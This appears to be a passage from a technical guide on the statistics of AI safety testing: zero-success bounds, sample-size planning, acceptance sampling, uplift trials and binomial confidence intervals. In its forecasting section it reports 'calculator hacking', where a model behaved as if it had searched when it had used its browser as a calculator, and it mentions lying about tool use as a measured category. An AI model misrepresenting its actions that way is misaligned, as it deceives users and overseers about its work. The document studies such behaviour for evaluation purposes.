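Trials that never produced usable evidence should also be recorded separately from negative results. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* set out to examine 72 combinations of component and demand condition. In 17 of them the system had generated too little data to compare, and another dropped out later. The study recorded all 18 as abstentions. Recording them as "no signal" would have made a component that nobody could observe look the same as a healthy one.

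*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives full credit only to reports that state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose those ranges before or after running the test. In the standard's sample text, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill, and calls for further testing. That test can therefore support a safety claim or leave it undecided, but no score would refute the claim outright.

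### Where the threshold comes from

So far the 1% has been simply given. It should depend on how often people will attempt the task and how much harm each success does:

expected harm = number of uses × true rate × harm per success

Suppose the developer expects 2,000 attempts a year to steal a database with the agent. A true success rate just under 1% would mean almost 20 thefts a year. If the developer could justify at most two, the threshold would have to be 0.1%, and by Kaur's figures the test would need about 3,000 runs without a theft instead of 299. If even a 1% chance of one theft in a year were too much, the threshold would be about 1 in 200,000, which is far too low to test by counting successes.

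All the inputs are uncertain, particularly the number of attempts, which may grow once people learn that the agent is good at the task. There is also no official threshold to use instead. The AI Security Institute leaves thresholds out of its template and refers to an agreement among governments at the Seoul summit to develop them together. It says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach a threshold, partly because the threshold itself may be in the wrong place.

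A developer must also decide how strong the evidence has to be before acting on it. The usual 5% risk of a false pass is a convention that takes no account of what a false pass would cost. Kaur derives a standard from two kinds of mistake: releasing an unsafe model, at cost C_miss, and delaying an acceptable one, at cost C_delay. Releasing the model is the better choice when its expected cost is no greater than that of waiting:

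P(unsafe | result) × C_miss ≤ P(acceptable | result) × C_delay

Let L be the loss ratio, C_miss / C_delay. Dividing both sides by P(acceptable | result) and by C_miss gives

P(unsafe | result) / P(acceptable | result) ≤ 1 / L

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe after the test. By Bayes' rule, these equal the prior odds (the odds before the test) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result from an unsafe model divided by its chance from an acceptable one. So the developer should release the model only if the likelihood ratio is no greater than

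τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

Kaur's example is a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, so τ is 0.01. Suppose "unsafe" means a true rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.5%. After n clean runs, the likelihood ratio is (0.99 / 0.995)^n, which falls to 0.01 at 915 runs. The developer's 299 runs would bring it only to 0.22, leaving this regulator with an 18% chance that the agent is unsafe. The same result passes the test with a 5% risk of a false pass.

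The algebra is sound, but someone has to choose its inputs, and the result depends heavily on the prior odds. With L still at 100, a sceptic who is 90% sure that the agent is unsafe would need 1,351 clean runs, while a developer who is 99% sure that it is acceptable would need two. The rule will therefore hardly restrain a developer who is confident enough beforehand, and developers tend to be confident about their own models.

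The loss ratio is a value judgement, and the people making it may have an interest in the answer. A delay mostly hurts the developer, while the harm may fall mostly on strangers, so a developer's L is likely to be lower than the public's. The choice of acceptable rate also changes the result. If that rate were 0.1% instead of 0.5% in Kaur's example, 509 runs with no successes would be enough, because zero successes distinguish 1% from 0.1% more easily than from 0.5%. The rule also assumes that the true rate is one of the two being compared, when it could be anything.

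These reasons don't justify discarding the rule, because a developer who picks 5% out of habit makes the same judgements without stating them. Kaur's reporting template has fields for L and the prior odds next to τ, so a regulator who disagrees with those values can redo the calculation.

### Forecasts that real use can refute

The running example takes place entirely in a simulated network, but Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made predictions that a released model's behaviour could contradict (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, answer instead. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. They used the rate of each kind in the simulation as their forecast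 for real use.

The team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the usage data. The final forecasts were therefore made after release but without knowledge of the outcome. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the work, describes them only as preregistered.

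Williams and colleagues' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a naive forecast that kept every rate the same as the previous model's. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did not (p = 0.66). They had also predicted that it would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts. It did with the April forecasts (p = 0.006), but the team then found an error in how it had calculated the forecasts from those tests, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say the result no longer counts as confirmatory.

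OpenAI's announcement emphasises the categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation beat the naive forecast in 8 of 11 cases. Safety teams most want to foresee these changes, but nobody can identify them until the usage data arrive, so the registered comparison is the fairer test of the method as a whole.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who claimed a rate below 10 per 100,000 would have passed the model on the forecast and found the claim false after release. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences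 between the simulation and the real product.

Their remaining hypothesis, which resembles a zero-success claim, was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They assumed that their audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 sampled conversations. A behaviour occurring at the 0.003% rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the risk of missing at least one could be as high as 5%.

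The audit found nothing new, as predicted. How severe a test this was depends on whether the audit catches everything that appears ten times, and the evidence for that is weak. In a retrospective check, it would have caught calculator hacking in an earlier model, but the behaviour was fairly common there. The threshold was also based on what the sample could detect, not on an estimate of harm. In a service that gives a million answers a day, 0.003% is about 30 incidents daily.

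In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan suggests scoring developers on how well they predict their own models' behaviour. A developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator, who prepares a wider set of tests of the same kind. The developer predicts the model's result on each new test without being able to run it, and the regulator compares the predictions with the actual results. A developer who does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how the model will behave outside the original tests. The regulator could then demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

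Chan's example uses yes-or-no predictions, which would not work for rare behaviour. Someone who always answered "no" about a task that succeeds in 1% of runs would be right 99% of the time without understanding anything. Williams and colleagues used a score that suits rates better. If a forecaster predicts a rate p and the test then shows K successes in N trials, the penalty is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

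Suppose one forecaster predicts a 1% success rate for the developer's agent and another predicts 0.1%. If 299 runs produce no successes, their penalties are 3.0 and 0.3, so the 0.1% forecast scores better. If three of the 299 runs succeed, the penalties are 16.8 and 21.0, so the 1% forecast scores better.

Chan would consider penalising developers more heavily for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it, but he points out that they would then have a reason to exaggerate every risk. He is also unsure whether the exercise is worth the effort. People may be uniformly bad at such predictions, in which case the scores would not distinguish between developers. A developer with doubts about a model could also simply run the wider set of tests.

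## Choosing the number of trials

After fixing a threshold and a tolerable risk of a false pass, a developer can calculate how many runs the test needs. With the running example's threshold of 1% and risk of 5%, the test needs 299 runs if the plan allows no successes. But an agent whose success rate is well below the threshold may still succeed once and so not pass. The number of runs should therefore depend on how safe the developer expects the agent to be, as well as on the claim.

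### From a threshold to a sample size

The risk of a false pass is greatest for an agent exactly at the threshold rate p0. To keep it at or below a limit α, the developer needs

(1 − p0)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p0) ≤ ln α. Because ln(1 − p0) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0)

With p0 = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the right side is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299. Other thresholds give:

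| Threshold rate | Runs without a success, 5% risk of a false pass | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Lowering α requires far fewer extra runs than lowering the threshold. At the 1% threshold, cutting the risk of a false pass from 5% to 1% adds 160 runs, while cutting the threshold to 0.1% and keeping α at 5% adds nearly 2,700. All these numbers assume independent runs and the exact binomial calculation. More runs would be needed if they were correlated, and the Wilson interval requires a different n.

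A red team can use the same table to decide how many runs to search for a behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, the team has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 299 runs.

For small rates, ln(1 − p0) is close to −p0, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3 / p0. By the same approximation, called the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after no successes in n trials is about 3/n. The rule slightly overstates the bound, giving 10% instead of 9.5% for 30 trials and 30% instead of 25.9% for ten. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favors the full formula for small early trials because it lets researchers choose α.

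The usual reference for the rule is a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Doctors were discussing it by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers its use in drug regulation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations.

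Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, and an AI developer should do the same. If the 299 runs are spread evenly over three kinds of network, zero successes gives an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate for each kind. To claim a rate below 1% for each kind, the developer would need 299 runs on each.

Such a bound is also a poor estimate. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, using 95% upper bounds to be cautious can backfire when the numbers go into further calculations. Combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. For example, if an agent has no successes in 299 runs on each of three harmful tasks, adding the three 1% bounds gives a bound of 3% on the sum of the success rates, but the 95% bound on that sum calculated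 directly from all 897 runs is only 1%.

### The chance that a safe agent passes

The formula for n ignores the chance that an agent will fail the test even though its true success rate is below the threshold. At a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold the developer claims, an agent has only a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a success. At rates closer to the threshold, the developer could spend weeks on a test that the agent will probably fail.

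Running more trials makes this worse if the plan still requires zero successes, because each extra run is another chance for one to occur. The solution is to allow a few successes and increase the number of runs to compensate. Factories have long inspected deliveries this way. In *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, a customer tests n parts from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c are defective. The limit c is called the acceptance number. For an agent with true rate p, the chance of passing is

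P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to c

For each value of c, the developer looks for the smallest n at which an agent at the threshold passes no more than 5% of the time. With a threshold of 1%, the plans are:

| Successes allowed (c) | Runs (n) | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 59% | 32% |
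| 2 | 628 | 97% | 71% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 80% | 46% |
| 4 | 913 | over 99% | 86% | 52% |
| 12 | 1,941 | over 99% | 99% | 82% |

Every row has the same risk of a false pass, just under 5%, so allowing successes does not make the test more lenient. One success in 473 runs supports "fewer than 1 in 100" as strongly as no successes in 299. The result with one success may be harder to defend in public, since the report has to include the time the agent did the harmful thing. A developer who can't accept that should probably reconsider the claim, because a true rate just under 1% would mean far more than one success in use. If the claim is that the agent cannot do the task at all, c has to be zero.

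In the quality-control textbook, the customer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. Factories conventionally set the customer's risk at 10% and the producer's at 5%. For a safety test, it makes more sense to put the stricter limit on the customer's risk, which is the chance of a false pass. The textbook also suggests lowering this risk when defects are costly.

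### Choosing n and c within a budget

A developer can choose the two numbers together as follows:

1. Fix the threshold and the tolerated risk of a false pass, as before.
2. Write down a planning rate, which is the true rate the developer expects the agent to have, and the reason for expecting it.
3. Decide how likely an agent with that rate should be to pass, for example 80%.
4. Start with c = 0 and find the smallest n that keeps the risk of a false pass within its limit. Calculate the chance of passing at the planning rate. If it is too low, raise c by one and repeat.
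5. Check whether the budget covers n. If it doesn't, change the claim or the tolerated risks before running anything.
6. Recalculate the result that would refute the claim. With 473 runs it is ten or more successes, compared with seven or more for 299.

The planning rate is the weakest part of the calculation. A pilot of 50 runs with no successes only puts the success rate below about 6%, so it can't distinguish an agent that succeeds 0.1% of the time from one that succeeds 0.5% of the time. The developer will have to rely on results from similar models or on judgement. A bad guess does not raise the risk of a false pass, but it may waste the test.

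Suppose the developer can do at most 500 runs. If it expects a true rate of 0.1%, the plan with 473 runs and one allowed success has a 92% chance of a pass. If it expects 0.5%, the same plan has only a 32% chance, and an 80% chance would take 1,941 runs. The developer could instead make the weaker claim that the rate is below 2%. A test of that claim with 456 runs and up to four allowed successes has a 92% chance of passing an agent with a true rate of 0.5%, with the same 5% risk of a false pass.

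The number of runs needed grows quickly as the expected rate approaches the threshold. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of a batch of 500 parts where a 5% defect rate is acceptable. A plan that usually rejects batches with 15% defects needs a sample of 51. If the customer wants to reject batches with 8% defects equally often, the sample rises to 226, almost half the batch.

The developer must register c, the number of successes allowed, along with n, the number of runs. Otherwise, a team that planned for no successes in 299 runs might see one, continue to 473 runs and claim that it had always planned to allow one success in 473. If the true success rate is 1%, a team with both chances would pass 7.6% of the time. A team can plan to check the results in stages, but it must use limits calculated for that purpose.

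### When a benchmark fixes the number

Many evaluators don't choose n at all, because they use a public set of prompts. Kaur calculated what a clean result would be worth on eight such sets, treating each prompt as an independent trial. At a true harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight have more than the 299 prompts needed to hold the risk of a false pass below 5%. At 0.1% none of them comes close:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Chance of no harmful answers at a true rate of 0.1% |
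|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 12.2% |

An evaluator who used AdvBench to claim a rate below 0.1% would therefore pass a model right at that threshold more often than not.

The calculation depends only on the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so it does not measure the quality of the prompts. Kaur acknowledges that the eight sets measure different things. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest test whether a model refuses too much, so a clean result on either would not mean that the model resists harmful requests. The audit is best read as a guide to which claims a test of a given size can support.

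### Comparing two rates

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes far more trials than bounding a single rate because both counts vary by chance. If the old model's true rate is 1% and the new one's is 0.5%, 299 runs of each would produce, on average, about 3 successes for the old model and 1.5 for the new one. It would be unsurprising to see two successes from each, or one from the old model and three from the new.

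The standard approximation for the number of trials per model is

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the two true rates, and z_α and z_β are values from the normal distribution set by the risk of a false alarm and the power, respectively. For a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679 prompts per model, the figure Kaur reports. A two-sided test, which also checks for a change for the worse, needs 4,670.

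When success rates are low, detecting that one model's rate is half another's takes about 37/p trials per model, where p is the higher rate. Bounding a single model's rate takes about 3/p trials, so comparing the two models takes about 25 times as many in total.

None of the eight benchmarks has 80% power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. In Kaur's simulations, power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench, and is 18.7% for HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests. If the starting rate is 8%, half of the benchmarks reach 80% power. A laboratory that finds no significant difference between two models on one of these benchmarks has therefore learned little about whether the harm rate halved.

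If both models show no successes, the developer can state an upper bound on each model's success rate but can't say which model is safer. Comparing the bounds can be misleading when the tests differ in size. An old model with no successes in 100 runs has an upper bound of 3.0%, and a new one with none in 299 runs has a bound of 1.0%, but the difference reflects only the number of runs.

### A trial with too few successes

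The same arithmetic applies to uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something harmful compared with ordinary tools. Each trial requires another participant, so extra trials are expensive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk substitutes for dangerous materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells,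 assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, based on pilot simulations. A one-sided test at the 5% level needed about 75 people per group to detect that difference with 90% power. 5 of 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the AI group (5.2%) actually finished.

The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have greatly reduced the completion rate or more than doubled it, so the result is not good evidence that they gave no help. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 16.9%, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rate they observed, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion and 73% power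 to detect a tripling.

The planned rate for the internet group combined estimated success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three tasks. Overestimating any one of these raises the planned rate, and DNA assembly and virus production proved much harder than expected. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters gave lower predictions, 12% and 27%. If those had been right, the trial would have had about 76% power. Both sets of estimates were too high, and Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or more time for participants.

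To plan a repeat with a completion rate of 6.6% in the internet group, the comparison formula gives these approximate sizes for a two-sided test at 5%:

| Effect of AI help on completion | People per group, 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it, to 13.2% | 320 | 530 |
| Triples it, to 19.8% | 100 | 165 |
| Multiplies it by five, to 33% | 32 | 53 |

Detecting a doubling with 90% power in a one-sided test, the original trial's standard, would take about 350 people per group. Participants in that trial already spent a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

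A trial needs fewer participants if its main outcome is one that more people reach. In the same trial, 68.8% of the AI group completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results suggest some benefit from AI, but the main outcome could not have shown it reliably. A future plan could make one of the intermediate steps the main outcome. But someone who can grow cells may still be far from producing a virus, so the plan would need a reason to think that the step predicts the final result.

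Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues replaced their preregistered test, which relies on a normal approximation, with Fisher's exact test, which doesn't. After the trial, they also cut the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original target, which was unrealistic given how little DNA they had supplied to participants. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen either change to favour one group. With rates this low, a plan should specify an exact test from the start.

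### Claiming that there is no difference

Unlike in the developer's zero-success test, the null hypothesis in an uplift study is usually that the AI makes no difference. A false pass then occurs when the study misses a real effect, and the study's power limits this risk. A study with the usual 80% power has a one-in-five chance of missing an effect of the size it was designed to detect.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. At 95% power, the risk of missing that effect is 5%, the same as the risk of a false pass in the zero-success test. A two-sided test needs about two-thirds more people for 95% power than for 80%.

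A standard of 95% power seems right for a study that will decide whether to release a model, but the sample size it requires depends heavily on the smallest effect considered worrying. A developer who chooses a large effect can meet the standard with a small study. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in performance as an example, and Hong and colleagues' trial had enough people to detect that with 95% power, even at the low completion rate it found. But if the task is making a dangerous virus, even doubling the number of people who can do it could be serious, and the trial was far too small to detect a doubling.

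When a study finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to run an equivalence test, as Gringras did, before claiming that the model is safe. The procedure combines two tests at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out an effect as large as the upper margin, and the other whether they rule out one as low as the lower margin. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. A safety claim often needs only the upper test, because it isn't a safety problem if AI help makes people worse at building viruses.

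The confidence interval in Hong and colleagues' study ends at 2.62, so their result would pass the upper test with a margin of five but fail with a margin of two. They had not registered either margin, so a reader who chose one now would already know whether the result would pass. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, a study needs about 360 people per group, assuming that AI help has no effect and 6.6% of people finish without it.

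Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. In a small study, an infinite ratio could easily be a false alarm. Suppose 1% of people can do a task with or without AI, and the study puts 50 in each group. There is a 24% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds and at least one person in the AI group does. For the difference to be significant at the one-sided 5% level under Fisher's exact test, the AI group would need at least five successes if the control group had none. A plan that uses the ratio should state such a minimum in advance.

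## The Wilson interval when no success is seen

A developer who sees no successes in 299 runs can calculate a 95% upper limit on the agent's true success rate in several standard ways. The results range from 0.64% to 1.53%, so the choice of method can decide whether the agent passes a test with a 1% threshold. Recent guidance for AI evaluations often recommends the Wilson interval, which in its usual form gives 1.27%. A developer who used the exact binomial formula to plan 299 runs could therefore see no successes and still appear to miss the 1% threshold.

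### Why the textbook interval has no width

Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval. It takes the observed rate p̂, which is the number of successes divided by n, and adds and subtracts a margin:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true rate. The multiplier z sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. With no successes, p̂ is 0, so the margin is also 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0 regardless of the number of trials.

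The formula fails because it uses the observed rate to estimate how much results vary. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% will show no successes in 299 runs 74% of the time, and each time the Wald interval will exclude the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in at most 26% of repeated tests, a share called its coverage.

More trials do not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. At a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% interval rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. With 591 trials, the interval after one success extends just above 0.5%. With 592, it ends just below 0.5%, so the interval misses the true rate after one success as well as after none.

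Brown and colleagues sampled 11 popular textbooks and found warnings about small counts, such as a requirement of at least 5 or 10 expected successes and failures. Any analyst who sees a count of zero should stop, but a script that prints a mean and a standard error will report 0% ± 0% without a warning.

The bootstrap, another common method, fails in the same way. It draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies between them. If all 299 results are failures, every new sample will contain only failures, so the interval again has no width.

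### Wilson's derivation

The Wilson interval, which the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927, contains every possible true rate p that is compatible with the result. Calculating it doesn't require estimating the standard error from the data.

If the true rate were p, the standard error would be √(p(1 − p)/n). The score test rejects p if the observed rate is more than z of these standard errors away:

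|p̂ − p| > z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The Wilson interval contains every p that this test does not reject. Statisticians call this inverting the test. The ends of the interval are the rates at which the two sides are equal, and squaring both sides gives

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) / n

This is a quadratic equation in p. If X is the number of successes, its two solutions are

[X + z²/2 ± z × √(n × p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

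When X is 0, p̂ is also 0 and the square root is just z/2. The two limits become

(z²/2 ± z²/2) / (n + z²)

so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

z² / (n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z² is 3.84, and ten runs without a success give an upper limit of 3.84 / (10 + 3.84), or 27.8%. To check this, suppose the true rate is 27.8%. The standard error for ten runs is then 14.2 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 27.8 points, so an observed rate of zero is exactly at the edge of what the test accepts.

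### How the methods compare at zero

The Wilson interval relies on a normal approximation to the binomial distribution. The exact interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial probabilities themselves. Its two-sided form allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit after zero successes is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For large n, this is about 3.69/n, compared with 3.84/n for Wilson. The order is reversed in small tests, where Wilson's limit is the lower of the two up to 45 trials and the higher from 46 onwards. Here are the upper limits of six two-sided 95% intervals when there are no successes:

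| Method | 10 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (textbook) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 21.7% | 2.47% | 0.83% | 0.25% |
| Wilson | 27.8% | 3.70% | 1.26% | 0.38% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 28.5% | 3.59% | 1.22% | 0.37% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 30.8% | 3.62% | 1.22% | 0.37% |
| Agresti–Coull | 32.1% | 4.44% | 1.52% | 0.46% |

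The Agresti–Coull interval simplifies Wilson's for teaching. At 95% confidence, it adds about two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula. It has the same centre as Wilson's interval but is wider. After zero successes in ten trials, its lower end is −4.3%, which analysts cut off at 0. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* that it has the greatest expected length of the alternatives they compared. This makes it a cautious choice for a safety claim, but wasteful if each run is expensive.

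The two Bayesian intervals differ only in their priors, the probabilities assigned to possible rates before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so it gives rates below 1% a probability of 1%. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 100%, and gives rates below 1% a probability of 6.4%. An analyst who starts with the Jeffreys prior therefore needs fewer clean runs to conclude that the rate is low. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit is 1.22% with the uniform prior and 0.83% with the Jeffreys prior.

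A standard 95% Bayesian interval leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side, so with a uniform prior and no successes in ten runs, it starts at 0.23%. If an agent never succeeds, its true rate is 0, and the interval would exclude that rate however many runs the developer added. Brown and colleagues avoid this for the Jeffreys interval by setting the lower limit to 0 whenever there are no successes.

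### The one-sided trap

A safety claim usually concerns only the upper limit, so a developer may prefer a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The exact method then uses 0.05 instead of 0.025, which gives the rule of three, a bound of about 3.0/n. Wilson's method uses z = 1.645 instead of 1.96, so z² falls to 2.71 and the bound becomes about 2.7/n.

The Wilson bound is lower because its approximation is inaccurate when no success is seen. An agent with a true success rate of 2.7/n averages 2.7 successes in n trials. Wilson's method approximates the distribution of counts with a symmetric bell curve, which gives a 5% chance of a result as low as zero. The real distribution is skewed, with more of its probability at low counts, so the real chance of zero is about 6.7%. The error is larger in small tests. After ten runs without a success, the one-sided Wilson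 bound is 21.3%, but an agent with exactly that rate would show no successes 9.1% of the time.

Brown and colleagues explain that the two-sided Wilson interval performs well because its errors at the two ends have opposite signs and largely cancel, which keeps the total error rate close to 5%. A developer who uses only the upper end doesn't benefit from this cancellation.

One remedy is a continuity correction, which adjusts the normal curve because counts are whole numbers. In a comment on Brown and colleagues' paper, George Casella favoured adding it to Wilson's interval so that coverage would not fall below the stated level. At zero successes it overcorrects, raising the one-sided bound from 2.7/n to about 3.6/n. The exact bound takes one line of arithmetic, so there is little reason to correct an approximation to it.

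### Planning with one method and reporting another

The developer's 299 runs come from the exact one-sided formula. If the report then uses a standard two-sided Wilson interval, the upper limit after zero successes is 1.27%, and the claim of "fewer than 1 run in 100" seems to fail. To bring the Wilson limit below a threshold p0, the developer needs

n ≥ z² × (1 − p0) / p0

which is 381 runs for a threshold of 1%. The other methods need different numbers:

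| Method, all at 95% | Runs without a success for a limit below 1% | Chance that an agent with a 1% true rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, one-sided | 191 | 14.7% |
| Jeffreys, two-sided | 250 | 8.1% |
| Wilson, one-sided | 268 | 6.8% |
| Exact, one-sided | 299 | 5.0% |
| Uniform prior, two-sided | 367 | 2.5% |
| Exact, two-sided | 368 | 2.5% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 381 | 2.2% |
| Agresti–Coull, two-sided | 460 | 1.0% |

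A plan that specifies only "a 95% confidence interval" allows every row of the table. A developer could run the test 191 times, see no successes, and then find a method that supports the claim. The risk of a false pass would be nearly three times what was intended. The plan must therefore name the method, the confidence level, and whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval matters even after zero successes, when only the upper limit is informative. If a developer planned a two-sided exact interval but switches to a one-sided bound after seeing no successes, the upper limit for 299 runs falls from 1.23% to just under 1.00%. The one-sided bound is sound evidence only if the developer chose it beforehand.

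The extra runs also make it harder for a safe agent to pass. With 381 runs instead of 299, the chance of passing drops from 74% to 68% at a true rate of 0.1%, and from 41% to 32% at 0.3%. For a developer who wants a 5% risk of a false pass, the only benefit of the two-sided Wilson limit is a result in a familiar format. For one who wants a risk nearer 2%, it would be clearer to state that risk and calculate n from it directly.

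### Wilson's coverage near zero

Wilson's interval is attractive mainly because its coverage is usually close to the stated level. Brown and colleagues found that in large samples where the expected number of successes is at least one, the coverage of the 95% interval never falls below about 92%, compared with 86% for the Wald interval.

For rarer events, Wilson's coverage has a sharp dip. At a true rate of 0.1765/n, it falls to 83.8% in large samples, and raising n only moves the dip to a lower rate. The errors come from tests in which the agent did succeed, so the dip is less alarming than it looks for safety evaluations, which often deal with rates in this region.

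Suppose the developer's agent has a true success rate of 0.05%. It will usually show no successes in 299 runs, and the Wilson interval, from 0 to 1.27%, will contain the true rate. But in 13.9% of tests it will succeed at least once. A single success gives an interval from 0.059% to 1.87%, whose lower end is slightly above the true rate, and more successes raise the lower end further. None of these intervals contains the true rate, so coverage is about 86%.

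In these cases the interval overstates how often the agent succeeds. This error can't produce a false pass, because the upper limit is still far above the true rate. Brown and colleagues' correction therefore reduces the lower limit for counts of one and two, and for a count of three in larger samples. After one success, for example, the lower limit falls from about 0.18/n to 0.051/n. The correction doesn't change either limit for a count of zero.

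The Jeffreys interval has a similar dip for the opposite reason. Its upper limit after zero successes is too low, which matters more for a safety claim. An agent with a true rate just above that limit has about an 8% chance of showing no successes, and the interval would then lie entirely below the true rate. Brown and colleagues correct this by using the exact two-sided limit when the count is zero, which raises the upper limit for ten trials from 21.7% to 30.8%.

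### Approximately 95% or at least 95%

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials and Agresti–Coull for more. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user requires that coverage never fall below the stated level. For most true success rates, the exact interval's coverage is well above 95%, so it is wider than necessary.

Several statisticians who commented on the paper insisted that a 95% interval should have at least 95% coverage. Casella objected to calling something a 95% interval when its coverage can be lower. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little, and compared the choice to hiring a fortune teller whose record exceeds expectations instead of one whose record falls short. Brown and colleagues replied that most modern statistical methods are only approximately valid, so users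 should read 95% as "close to 95%".

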